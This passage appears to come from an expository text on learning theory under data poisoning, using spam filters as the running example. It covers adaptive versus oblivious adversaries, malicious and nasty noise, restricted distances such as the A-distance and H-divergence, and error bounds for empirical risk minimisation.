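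They proved that this works when the adversary can only add examples, and conjectured that it works in general. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the general statement, which they first published in 2024. Take any algorithm, and any yes-or-no test of its output, such as "is the clean error of this filter above 5 percent?" Consider the highest probability of a "yes" that an adversary can bring about. This probability is the same, to within γ, for the original algorithm against oblivious adversaries and for the subsampled algorithm against adaptive ones, provided that m is at least a constant times

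n⁴(ln r)²/γ⁴.

Here r is the largest number of values that the adversary can give to any one example, including its original value. If the adversary can only delete examples, or only flip labels between spam and legitimate, then r = 2. If the adversary can replace a message with any other, r is the number of possible messages, so ln r is roughly proportional to the length of a message in bits.

Blanc and Valiant show that some adaptive attacks produce subsamples that no single oblivious attack can closely reproduce. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary can change half of them. An adaptive adversary changes the minority tosses to match the majority, so the sample is all heads or all tails, each with probability ½. Any two tosses in the subsample then agree, yet each is equally likely to be heads or tails, which is impossible for independent draws from one fixed distribution.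 However, an oblivious adversary could get the same result by first choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

The proof shows that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack looks nearly the same as a random choice among oblivious attacks. The success probability of a random choice is the average over its options, so at least one of these oblivious attacks is at least as likely to succeed as the average.

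To find the options, imagine revealing k of the m corrupted examples. Each possible outcome defines one option. Two things must hold once the k examples are known:

1. *The other examples in a random subsample are nearly independent.* A result from statistical physics and computer science, the pinning lemma, guarantees this if k is of order n² ln r/γ², because the revealed examples account for most of the dependence that the adversary created.
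2. *The attack stays within the oblivious adversary's budget.* Knowing k examples tells us a little about the clean sample, which could make the corruption look larger than it was. This effect is small if m is at least of order n²k ln r/γ².

Substituting the first quantity into the second gives the bound on m.

The bound is far too large to use directly. For n = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and r = 2, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, leaving out the constant. The theorem is useful because it rules out an exponential gap between the two adversaries, however the algorithm uses its data.

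Empirical risk minimisation doesn't need the repair. If an adaptive adversary replaces εn of n training messages, the number of errors any filter in the class makes on them changes by at most εn, whatever the adversary has seen, so the filter's training error changes by at most ε. With high probability, every filter's training error was within α of its clean error before the attack, so it is within ε + α afterwards. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, consider it unlikely that the type of adversary affects how much data classification needs, because empirical risk minimisation can handle even the strongest adversaries.

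### Where seeing the sample matters

For other tasks, adaptive adversaries do force the learner to collect more data. Blanc and Valiant give a simple example. Suppose a spammer uses some of K possible templates, each equally often, and the provider wants to estimate how many the spammer uses, to within a constant factor. With clean data, the provider can look for repeats. As in the birthday paradox, repeats start to appear once the sample size reaches about the square root of the number of templates in use. That number is at most K, so about √K messages are enough.

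An oblivious adversary who deletes half of the distribution can at most double the probability of each remaining template, which does not hide the repeats. An adaptive adversary who can delete half of the sample removes every message that repeats a template, and the provider then needs about K messages, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a list of a million templates, the provider needs roughly a thousand messages against the oblivious adversary and roughly a million against the adaptive one.

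Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a standard statistical problem. Each example consists of D measurements with independent normal noise of variance 1, and the task is to decide whether the true mean is zero or at least a distance s away from zero. Against an adaptive adversary, the number of examples needed is of order

max(√D/s², Dε²/s⁴),

up to logarithmic factors. Against an oblivious adversary, when D is much larger than any fixed power of 1/ε and 1/s that matters here, it is of order Dε³/s⁴. The ratio is 1/ε, so with 1 percent poison an adaptive adversary can force the tester to collect about a hundred times as much data. The gap remains if the adversary can only add examples. However, *estimating* the mean takes about D/s² examples against either adversary, and there is strong evidence that the gap in testing disappears for algorithms that run in polynomial time.

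These results bear on whether a provider should keep its training data secret. Canonne and colleagues suggest secrecy as a possible partial defence, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that it does not add much robustness. The two views are compatible because secrecy can reduce the amount of data a provider needs by a polynomial factor, which may be a lot in practice, but a provider with enough data can do without it. For some tasks, secrecy helps very little. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that when the task is to choose between two known distributions, an adaptive adversary is no stronger, up to a constant factor in sample size, than an oblivious one with a very slightly larger ε.

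Because of its factor ln r, the bound does not settle what happens when the number of possible examples is infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that in this case a task can be possible against an oblivious adversary who adds examples but impossible, with any amount of data, against an adaptive one. The task is to estimate an unknown distribution that belongs to a known class, with an error of at most a constant times the poisoned fraction plus an arbitrarily small amount.

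Each distribution in the class puts most of its probability on one shared outcome. It spreads a small part evenly over a finite set of numbers and puts an even smaller part on a marker that identifies this set. With clean data, the learner waits until a marker appears and then knows the distribution exactly. An adaptive adversary who can delete examples removes the markers. The learner is left with a few numbers, all different, and cannot tell whether they come from a vast set or from a much smaller set inside it.

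An adversary who can only add examples creates the same confusion with false markers. If the true set is vast, they look at the numbers in the sample, pick a smaller set that contains them all, and add its marker. If the true set is the smaller one, they add the vast set's marker, so the learner sees both markers in either case. An oblivious adversary can't do this reliably, because they would have to pick the smaller set before seeing the numbers, and some numbers would fall outside it.

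This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's bound, which becomes infinite when r does. It shows that some dependence on the number of possible examples is unavoidable. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived", and a mail provider stores messages of limited length, so the number of possible messages is finite.

### Malicious, nasty and label-only noise

Learning theory has its own names for several of these attacks, which differ in what the adversary can change and how much the adversary sees beforehand.

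| What the adversary can do | Oblivious version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples | Huber's model | Adding after seeing the clean sample |
| Delete examples | P conditioned on an event | Deleting after seeing the clean sample |
| Change labels only | Agnostic noise | Nasty classification noise |
| Replace examples | Any Q within distance δ of P | Nasty noise, or strong contamination |

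Malicious noise, Valiant's 1985 model, belongs in the first row, between the two columns. When the adversary substitutes an example, they know the earlier examples but not the later ones. Although this looks like replacement, the clean examples that disappear are chosen at random, so the effect is the same as adding poison to a smaller clean sample. Blanc and Valiant show that malicious noise is equivalent to both versions of addition, again up to a polynomial increase in sample size.

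Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and picks which examples to replace. The number of replacements follows the same binomial distribution as under malicious noise, so the adversary gains only the power to choose. Blanc and colleagues compared the two noise models and asked how much this power helps the adversary against polynomial-time algorithms.

If the learner has to work for every clean distribution, the power to choose is worth little. As before, split the replacement into a deletion, which turns P into R, and an addition. A learner that withstands malicious noise on every distribution also withstands it on R, so it finds a classifier h with low error under R. Since P is a mixture of R and the deleted part, the mixture identity gives

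err_P(h) ≤ (1 − ε) err_R(h) + ε.

The deletion therefore adds at most ε to the error. This argument covers an oblivious adversary, and subsampling extends it to an adaptive one.

The argument fails if the learner only has to work for one particular clean distribution, because R may be a distribution it cannot handle. Blanc and colleagues show that the gap can then be arbitrarily large, assuming, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. In their construction, some of the labels encode a secret key many times over, and no efficient algorithm can predict the other labels without the key. An adversary who only adds examples can put a false label next to a true one, but the learner can see the contradiction, treat that bit of the key as missing, and recover it with an error-correcting code. An adversary who replaces examples overwrites the true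 labels and leaves no contradiction. For any number t, an efficient algorithm can learn some version of this problem with malicious noise at some rate ε, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy with nasty noise at rate ε/t.

For many learners the gap is only a factor of two. Some algorithms ignore contradictory examples, so adding the same message once as spam and once as legitimate does not affect their output. Against such an algorithm, an adversary can cancel a clean example by adding a copy with the opposite label. Replacing one example takes two additions, one to cancel the old example and one to insert the new one. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at rate ε, it can therefore be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below ε/2.

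## Distances that look only at chosen sets

The total variation distance compares P and Q on every event. A provider that chooses its filter from a fixed class needs to compare them only on the class's error sets, each of which contains the labelled messages that one filter gets wrong. Comparing P and Q on fewer sets gives a smaller distance, which the provider can estimate from data.

Let 𝒜 be any family of sets of labelled examples. The set-restricted distance over 𝒜 is

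d_𝒜(P, Q) = max over A in 𝒜 of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where the maximum is again strictly a supremum. If 𝒜 contains every event, this is the total variation distance δ. For a smaller family it is at most δ, and it can be zero even when P and Q differ.

### Error sets and accuracy

Let 𝒜 consist of the error sets E_h of all classifiers h in a class H, and write d_E for the resulting distance. The error of h under P is P(E_h), so

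d_E(P, Q) = max over h in H of |err_P(h) − err_Q(h)|.

The distance d_E is the largest change in accuracy of any classifier in the class, so it is the smallest bound that holds for all of them. The total variation distance is also an upper bound, but it can be larger. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, defined d_E for all bounded losses, to study tasks such as spam detection in which the data change over time.

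In the example with three kinds of mail, poisoning moved probability 0.1 from letters to advertisements, and δ was 0.1. Suppose the provider considers only two filters, one that blocks only advertisements and one that blocks both advertisements and newsletters. Their error sets are the empty set and the set of newsletters. Poisoning changes the probability of neither set, so d_E is 0. If the provider also considers a filter that lets everything through, its error set is the set of advertisements, and d_E rises to 0.1.

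The two distances can differ by almost as much as possible. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example with two features. The first feature is uniform between −1 and 1 under both distributions. The second is uniform between −1 and R under P, and between −R and 1 under Q. The distributions overlap only where the second feature lies between −1 and 1, so the total variation distance is (R − 1)/(R + 1), or 0.98 for R = 99. But if the classifiers are thresholds on the first feature, and the label also depends only on that feature, every classifier has the same error under P and Q. Similarly, poison that changes only the length of messages does not affect a filter that only counts suspicious words.

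Under mixture contamination, the probability of every set changes by ε times the difference between N and P, so

d_𝒜(P, Q) = ε · d_𝒜(P, N).

When 𝒜 consists of the error sets of a class of filters, d_𝒜(P, N) is the largest difference between any one filter's error rate on poison and its error rate on clean mail. If 1 percent of the mail is poison and this largest difference is at most 20 percentage points, the poison changes no filter's measured accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

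The provider can rarely rely on this, because the adversary chooses N and can choose to send only messages that an accurate filter in the class misclassifies. Such messages raise that filter's error by nearly ε, so the restricted distance is hardly better than total variation against this kind of poison. It is more useful for measuring a shift that has already happened.

### Level sets

Restricting the sets also works for averages other than accuracy. Let f be a test function with values between a and b. For any example z, f(z) − a is the length of the range of thresholds t, from a upwards, that f(z) exceeds. Averaging over z gives

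E_P[f] = a + ∫ from a to b of P(f > t) dt.

The same formula holds for Q, and subtracting one from the other leaves

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = ∫ from a to b of [P(f > t) − Q(f > t)] dt.

The integrand is at most δ in absolute value, so the averages differ by at most (b − a)δ, which proves the earlier inequality again. The integrand depends only on the level sets {f > t}, so the provider can replace δ with the largest difference in probability over those sets.

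In the reading-time example, users spend 60 seconds on a letter, 30 on a newsletter and none on an advertisement. For t below 30, the level set is "letter or newsletter", whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7. For t between 30 and 60, it is "letter", whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The integral is 30 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.1 = 6 seconds. If the times for letters and newsletters are swapped, the level set for t between 30 and 60 is "newsletter", whose probability does not change, so the average falls by only 3 seconds.

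Zhu and colleagues define the generalised Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for a family F of test functions as the largest difference between the probabilities under P and Q of any event "f is at least t", where f is in F and t is any number. If F contains every function, this distance equals total variation. If examples are single numbers and F contains only f(x) = x, it is the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions.

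This weaker distance is enough even for the limit on unbounded functions. Suppose the probability of each event "f is at least t" differs by at most κ between P and Q, and f has variance at most σ² under both. Zhu and colleagues show that if we delete the largest values of f from P and the smallest from Q, up to probability κ in each case, the remaining part of P has a mean no higher than the remaining part of Q. By the resilience argument, each deletion moves a mean by at most σ√(κ/(1 − κ)), so the mean of P exceeds the mean of Q by at most 2σ√(κ/(1 − κ)). The same holds with P and Q exchanged. This is the earlier limit with κ in place of δ.

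### Why finite samples need the restriction

A provider has only samples from P and Q. A continuous distribution is at total variation distance 1 from any sample drawn from it, however large. Messages come from a finite list, but the list is too long for this to help much. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, cite a result that some pairs of distributions over K outcomes are far apart in total variation, yet no method can reliably tell them apart with fewer than about K^(2/3) examples. For a trillion possible messages, that is about a hundred million examples.

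Kifer and colleagues also object that total variation is too sensitive. Suppose P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and Q is the same distribution without the numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. Their total variation distance is 0.1, although hardly any application would depend on the difference. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is less than one billionth.

The restricted distance between a distribution and its sample does shrink as the sample grows, provided that the family of sets has finite VC dimension. The argument has three steps:

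1. *One set.* The share of n independent examples that fall in a fixed set A is an average of n values, each 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, it differs from P(A) by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²).
2. *Finitely many sets.* For K sets, the probability that at least one share is off by more than t is at most K times as large. With probability at least 1 − β, all the shares are therefore within √(ln(2K/β)/(2n)) of the true probabilities.
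3. *Infinitely many sets.* Compare the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If some set has a share far from its true probability in the first sample, its shares in the two samples will probably differ as well. This comparison depends only on which of the 2n points each set contains, so the number of different selections takes the place of K.

The sets "x is at most t" can select only 2n + 1 different groups from 2n points on a line. By Sauer's lemma, the number of groups that a family of VC dimension d can select grows no faster than a constant times n^d. The logarithm of that number is much smaller than n, so the exponential factor shrinks faster than the number of groups grows. The family of all events can select any of 2^(2n) groups, and this number grows too fast for the exponential factor to offset.

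A sharper version of the argument removes the logarithm of n. Zhu and colleagues state it as follows: with probability at least 1 − β, the restricted distance between P and its sample is at most

C√((d + ln(1/β))/n)

for some constant C. For two samples of m examples each, Kifer and colleagues prove that the measured differences are all within t of the true ones, except with probability at most 4e^(−mt²/4) times the number of selections from 2m points. With 10,000 messages in each sample and threshold events on message length, this guarantees an accuracy of 0.08 with probability above 99 percent. The number of possible messages does not enter the calculation.

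Error sets have the same VC dimension as the class of classifiers. If the class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, then for any fixed labelling of those inputs, its error sets can pick out every subset of the labelled pairs. Including the same input with both labels can't raise the dimension, because a classifier gets exactly one of the two pairs wrong. The sampling error α in the earlier guarantee for empirical risk minimisation is the restricted distance d_E between a distribution and the training sample.

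### A distribution against a grid

Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q put probability 1/k on each of the points 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. The set of these k points has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1 for every k.

Now compare only the sets "x is at most t". For k sorted points x₁, …, x_k and a distribution with continuous cumulative distribution function F, *Testing Identity of Distributions under Kolmogorov Distance in Polylogarithmic Space* (2024) gives the distance as the largest value, over all i, of

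i/k − F(x_i) and F(x_i) − (i − 1)/k.

Here F(x_i) = i/k, so the two expressions are 0 and 1/k, and the distance is 1/k. Moving every point left by half a step reduces it to 1/(2k). No placement gives a smaller distance, because the two expressions always add up to 1/k. Random points are less evenly spread, so for k = 1,000 their distance is typically about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for the original grid.

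Suppose that x is a message's score and that messages scoring above ½ are spam. A filter that blocks every message above t errs on the scores between t and ½. The probabilities of this interval under P and Q differ by at most 1/k, so testing the filter on the grid gives its error under P to within 1/k. A small restricted distance gives no such guarantee for classifiers outside the class. For example, a filter with a list of exceptions could misclassify only the k grid points, giving it an error of 0 under P and 1 under Q.

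### The versions in the literature

The same idea appears in several fields under different names, but the definitions differ in which sets they compare and whether those sets involve labels.

Kifer and colleagues introduced the A-distance to detect changes in a stream of data. Their method compares a fixed window of older data with a moving window of recent data and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. The set whose frequency differs most between the two windows also describes the change. If the sets are ranges of message length, for example, the provider might learn that messages of 4 to 6 kilobytes have become more common.

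Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used the idea for domain adaptation, in which a learner has labelled data from one distribution but few or no labels from the distribution where it will be used. Without those labels, the learner cannot compare the two distributions on error sets, so the paper's H-divergence compares them on the sets of inputs that a classifier in H labels 1. Its symmetric-difference divergence (HΔH) compares them on the sets of inputs where two classifiers in H disagree. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalised the HΔH-divergence to other losses and called the result the discrepancy distance. They also credit a 1996 book by Devroye and others with the A-distance, under the name "generalized Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance".

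| Distance | What it compares | Uses labels | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-distance | Any chosen family of sets | If the sets do | Yes |
| H-divergence | Inputs that a classifier labels 1 | No | Yes |
| HΔH-divergence | Inputs on which two classifiers disagree | No | Yes |
| Discrepancy distance | Average loss between two classifiers | No | No |
| Labelled discrepancy | Average loss against the true labels | Yes | No |
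| Generalised Kolmogorov–Smirnov (Zhu and colleagues) | Events "f is at least t" | If f does | No |

The factor of 2 is a convention, but it matters when comparing numbers because an H-divergence of 0.1 corresponds to a difference in probability of 0.05. When the loss counts errors, the labelled discrepancy is d_E, and the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for every classifier h in the class,

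err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the smallest value of err_P(g) + err_Q(g) for any classifier g in H. To see why, let g be the classifier that achieves this minimum. If h is wrong under P, then either g is wrong or h and g disagree, so err_P(h) is at most err_P(g) plus the probability under P that h and g disagree. This probability is at most ½ d_HΔH higher than under Q. Under Q, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement is at most err_Q(h) + err_Q(g). Adding these up gives the bound.

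The joint error λ appears in the bound because the learner has no labels from P. It is small if one classifier does well on both distributions, but the learner cannot check this from unlabelled data alone. According to *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), most later bounds for domain adaptation also contain a term that nobody can estimate.

The bound can also be loose. Suppose P and Q are equal and the class contains a single filter with an error of 10 percent. The bound then gives 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 percent. Mansour and colleagues prove an alternative that keeps the discrepancy distance but replaces err_Q(h) and λ with three terms: the clean error of the best classifier for P, the disagreement under Q between h and the best classifier for Q, and the disagreement under Q between the two best classifiers. In this example every term except the clean error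 is zero, so the alternative bound gives 10 percent, the filter's actual error.

### Attacks that change only the labels

Any distance computed only from inputs can be zero even when the data have been poisoned. Suppose an adversary relabels 1 percent of all mail from spam to legitimate and changes nothing else. The distribution of messages does not change, so the H-divergence, the HΔH-divergence and the discrepancy distance are all zero for any hypothesis class. Even the total variation distance between the two input distributions is zero.

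The measured accuracy still changes. A filter that makes no errors on clean mail now has a measured error of 1 percent, because it blocks messages that are now labelled legitimate. If a filter lets everything through, its measured error falls by 1 percentage point. In general, if a filter blocks a share s of the relabelled messages, its measured error changes by ε(2s − 1). The distance d_E therefore equals the flipped fraction ε whenever some filter in the class blocks either all or none of the relabelled messages.

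Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the H-divergence is always zero if the class contains only "label everything 1" and "label everything 0". The labelled distance d_E can be above zero even for this class. The filter that lets everything through is wrong exactly on spam, so d_E is the change in the share of spam, which is 0.1 in the example with three kinds of mail.

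The bound with λ remains correct under label flipping because λ accounts for the error that the flipped labels add. If some filter in the class is perfect on clean mail, its error is 0 under P and ε under Q, so λ is at most ε. But a provider that monitors only the measurable part of the bound would conclude that nothing has changed.

Zhao and colleagues give a more extreme case. On one distribution, inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. On the other, inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 is perfect on both. Many domain adaptation methods transform the inputs to make two distributions look alike. Here, adding 1 to negative inputs and subtracting 1 from positive ones makes both input distributions uniform between 0 and 1. But the labels are now opposite at every point, so the errors of any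 classifier on the two transformed distributions add up to 1. The transformation reduces the input distance to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1.

Input-only distances are enough in one case, when the adversary leaves all labels correct and the true labelling rule is itself a classifier in the class. The error set of h is then the set where h disagrees with that rule, which is one of the sets that the HΔH-divergence compares. As Mohri and Muñoz Medina note, the labelled discrepancy is then no larger than the unlabelled one. The provider can estimate the unlabelled discrepancy from messages without labels, but to rely on this bound it has to know that nobody has tampered with the labels.

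### Estimating the distance from trusted data

A provider with some messages whose labels it trusts can estimate d_E directly. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) studies a learner with a small trusted dataset and many datasets of similar or larger size from sources that may be corrupt. For each source, the learner looks for the classifier whose error rate differs most between the source's data and the trusted data.

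This search is ordinary training in disguise:

1. Flip every label in the untrusted dataset.
2. Merge it with the trusted dataset, giving each the same total weight.
3. Train a classifier to make as few errors as possible on the merged data.
4. Add its error rate on the flipped data to its error rate on the trusted data, and subtract the sum from 1.

A classifier's error rate on the flipped data is one minus its error rate on the original data. Step 4 therefore gives the classifier's error rate on the untrusted data minus its error rate on the trusted data, and training makes this difference as large as possible. The class must contain the opposite of each of its classifiers, so that a difference in the other direction also counts. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the flipped labels contradict the trusted ones, and the error rates on the flipped and trusted data add up to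 1, apart from sampling error. If these error rates are 0.45 and 0.49 instead, the estimated distance is 0.06.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the H-divergence in much the same way, by training a classifier to tell which of two datasets an input came from. For most classes of classifier, finding the one with the fewest errors is computationally intractable, so both groups minimise a convex substitute for the error count. The classifier they find gives only a lower bound on the distance between the two datasets, so a poor search makes an untrusted source look cleaner than it is.

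Konstantinov and Lampert use the distances to decide how much weight each source should have in training. If source i has m_i examples and an estimated distance d_i, they choose weights w_i that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ w_i d_i + c√(Σ w_i²/m_i).

The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using many examples. A very large c weights every example equally, while a c near zero puts all the weight on the closest source. The learner chooses c by cross-validation on the trusted data.

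They tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, predicting whether each review was positive. For each product, the learner had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. The method's mean error was 28.9 percent, against 30.1 percent with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 percent with all reviews weighted equally. Nobody had corrupted the reviews, so the experiment tested how the method handles data of varying relevance.

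In a second experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert divided 30,000 animal images into one trusted group and 59 untrusted sources of 500 images each, then corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on all the data in 468 of 510 comparisons, and never significantly worse. Two of the six corruptions changed only the labels. When 30 sources had all their labels set to 1, the method beat training on all the data for all 85 predicted attributes. When 30 sources had their labels randomly shuffled, it did so for 69 of the 85. In these label-only cases, a distance based only on the images would have measured only sampling error.

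### What trusted data cannot reveal

These sources were entirely corrupt, but a small amount of poison spread through one large dataset is much harder to detect. The sampling error of the estimate is of order √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension of the class and m is the size of the smaller dataset, usually the trusted one. With d = 100 and 1,000 trusted messages, this is about 0.3. To detect a shift of 0.01, the provider would need on the order of a million trusted messages. With that many, it could train the filter on them and ignore the untrusted data.

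This worst-case calculation is pessimistic for ranking sources. In the Amazon experiment, the method reduced the error even though it used 25 features and only 100 trusted reviews, too few for any useful guarantee. But a low estimate from such a small sample does not prove that a source is clean.

Poison that looks unlike any clean mail is easier to find. Kifer and colleagues propose a relative version of the distance, which divides the difference |P(A) − Q(A)| by the square root of the average probability of A (or of its complement, if that is smaller). A rise from 0 to 1 percent then counts for more than a rise from 50 to 51 percent. Detecting that a set's probability has risen from 0 to η takes on the order of 1/η examples, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/η². For η = 0.01, that means hundreds or thousands of messages instead of tens of thousands. The relative distance helps little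 against an adversary who relabels ordinary messages of a kind that users already sometimes mislabel.

The distance also depends on the class of classifiers. If the provider estimates it for simple filters and later trains a more flexible one, it has to estimate the distance again, and the larger VC dimension requires more trusted data. Restricting the comparison further, to classifiers close to a good one, makes the distance smaller. *Best-Effort Adaptation* notes that such local distances are impossible to estimate in standard domain adaptation, where the learner has no labels from the target distribution. Trusted labels make estimation possible, but the estimate still has sampling error.

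Finally, the trusted sample has to be a clean sample from P. If the adversary has poisoned it in the same way as the rest of the data, both datasets come from Q and the estimated distance is close to zero, however far Q is from P. The estimate can also be unreliable when sources keep their data private. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest sending the trusted data to each source, which then computes its own distance and reports it. A dishonest source could report a false number, so they propose running the calculation on secure hardware if necessary. This guarantees that the source calculates the distance correctly, but not that it uses the same data later in training.

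## The error of a classifier trained on poisoned data

A mail provider chooses its filter after the poison has arrived, so a guarantee about training has to cover every way the poison can reorder the filters in the class. A limit on how far each fixed filter's error can move is not enough. In the earlier example of two filters, a change of one point in each measured error lowered the provider's clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

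The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation rests on four premises:

1. The mail that the filter will later classify comes from the clean distribution P.
2. The total variation distance between P and the corrupted distribution Q is at most δ.
3. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from a class fixed in advance.
4. The sample is large enough that every classifier in the class has a training error within α of its error under Q.

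The excess error is then at most 2δ + 2α. If the adversary can only add examples, the bound becomes (ε + 2α)/(1 − ε), which is roughly half as large when α is small.

### The proof of 2δ

Suppose first that the sample is unlimited, so that α is zero. Let h* be the classifier in the class with the lowest error under P, and ĥ the one with the lowest error under Q. Then:

1. err_P(ĥ) ≤ err_Q(ĥ) + δ, because no classifier's error differs by more than δ between P and Q.
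2. err_Q(ĥ) ≤ err_Q(h*), because ĥ has the lowest error under Q.
3. err_Q(h*) ≤ err_P(h*) + δ, because the limit of δ applies to h* as well.

Together these give err_P(ĥ) ≤ err_P(h*) + 2δ. The proof adds one δ for moving from P to Q, where the learner chooses ĥ, and another for moving back. The limit of δ holds for all classifiers at once, so it holds for ĥ even though ĥ depends on the poison.

For the loss to reach 2δ, the poisoning has to make ĥ look better by δ and h* look worse by δ. The adversary must remove only examples that ĥ alone gets wrong and replace them with examples that h* alone gets wrong. Flipping the label of a message that only ĥ misclassifies does both, because h* then becomes the only filter that gets it wrong.

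*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives an attack of this kind. In a version adapted to mail, the filter counts the suspicious words in a message and may assign any label to each count. At least one such filter makes no errors on clean mail. The adversary picks a set of counts whose messages make up 2 percent of the mail, and flips slightly more than half of the labels at each of these counts. Empirical risk minimisation takes the majority label for each count, so it gets all of that 2 percent wrong, although the adversary relabelled little more than 1 percent of the mail. The constant 2 is therefore exact for empirical risk minimisation, but other learners may do better.

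The attack depends on the adversary choosing which messages get wrong labels. Diochnos also presents a theorem by Sloan about an adversary who gets the chance to change each label independently with probability ε, and who may decline. As long as ε is below one half, the correct label of every message stays more likely than the wrong one. In the realisable case, the perfect filter then has the lowest error under Q, and the clean error of empirical risk minimisation goes to zero as the sample grows. With 20 percent of labels flipped in this way, δ is 0.2 and the general limit is 40 percent, but the only lasting effect is that the learner needs a larger sample. For a finite class, Diochnos's formula for the sample size contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8 here.

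### Using only the error sets

The proof compares P and Q only on the error sets of ĥ and h*. The set-restricted distance d_E, which is the largest change in the error of any classifier in the class, can therefore replace δ:

err_P(ĥ) ≤ err_P(h*) + 2d_E(P, Q).

*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) proves the same result with a 4 in place of the 2. Each set in the paper's family fixes both the true label and the predicted one. For example, legitimate messages that the filter blocks make up one set. An error set is the union of two such sets, blocked legitimate mail and delivered spam, so its probability can change by up to twice the distance defined by that family.

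The restricted form matters because a learner can sometimes reduce d_E before training. Jain and Orlitsky study data that arrive in batches, such as 100 messages from each user, where an adversary controls a fraction ε of the batches. In an honest batch of n messages, the share in any given set is usually within about 1/√n of the true share. The learner can therefore remove batches whose share is far from the median. The poisoned batches that remain are close to the median, so together they move each share by only about ε/√n.

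After this cleaning, the excess error of empirical risk minimisation is at most a constant times ε√(ln(1/ε)/n), given enough batches. If 1 percent of batches are bad and n = 100, the expression is about 0.2 percent. Jain and Orlitsky give a polynomial-time version for classifiers on a line that label at most k intervals as positive, but not for every class. The result requires every honest batch to come from P or a distribution close to it, whereas real users receive different kinds of mail.

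### Poison that the adversary can only add

Under mixture contamination, a classifier's error under Q is (1 − ε) times its clean error plus ε times its error on the poison N. Since ĥ has the lowest error under Q,

(1 − ε) err_P(ĥ) + ε err_N(ĥ) ≤ (1 − ε) err_P(h*) + ε err_N(h*).

Moving the clean errors to one side and dividing by 1 − ε gives

err_P(ĥ) − err_P(h*) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) · (err_N(h*) − err_N(ĥ)).

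The difference in brackets is at most 1, so the excess error is at most ε/(1 − ε).

The bound is smaller when the adversary can only add messages, because an added message shifts the comparison between the filters h* and ĥ less than a relabelled one does. Relabelling a message can add an error to h* and remove one from ĥ, which changes the difference between their error counts by two. Adding a message that only h* gets wrong changes the difference by one, since the adversary cannot remove the clean messages that ĥ gets wrong. The factor 1/(1 − ε) appears because clean mail makes up only a share 1 − ε of the training data, so each clean error counts for less.

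Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, prove a bound that connects the two cases. Written for poisoning, it states that for every classifier h and every number λ ≥ 0,

err_P(h) ≤ λ err_Q(h) + u(λ),

where u(λ) is the total amount by which the density p exceeds λq. To prove it, note that at every point of the error set, p is at most λq plus its excess over λq. With λ = 1 the excess is δ, which gives the familiar limit. Under mixture contamination, q is at least (1 − ε)p everywhere, so λ = 1/(1 − ε) makes the excess zero. In the realisable case, ĥ has an error of at most ε under Q, because h* does, and the clean error of ĥ is again at most ε/(1 − ε).

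In the example with three kinds of mail, poisoning reduced the share of letters from 50 to 40 percent, and no other kind became rarer. If a filter has a measured error of 20 percent, the bound with λ = 1 limits its clean error to 30 percent, and the bound with λ = 1.25 limits it to 25 percent.

Added poison is harmless if h* makes no errors on either clean mail or the poisoned messages, because err_N(h*) is then zero and the formula containing it gives zero excess error. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) makes this point for finite samples. In the realisable case, an adversary who adds only correctly labelled examples cannot significantly raise the overall error rate, which stays of order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension and m is the size of the training set. For d = 100 and a million messages, d/m is 0.01%.

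### The limits in numbers

The table takes δ equal to the poisoned fraction and leaves out sampling error.

| Poisoned fraction | Limit if the adversary can replace (2δ) | Limit if the adversary can only add (ε/(1 − ε)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |

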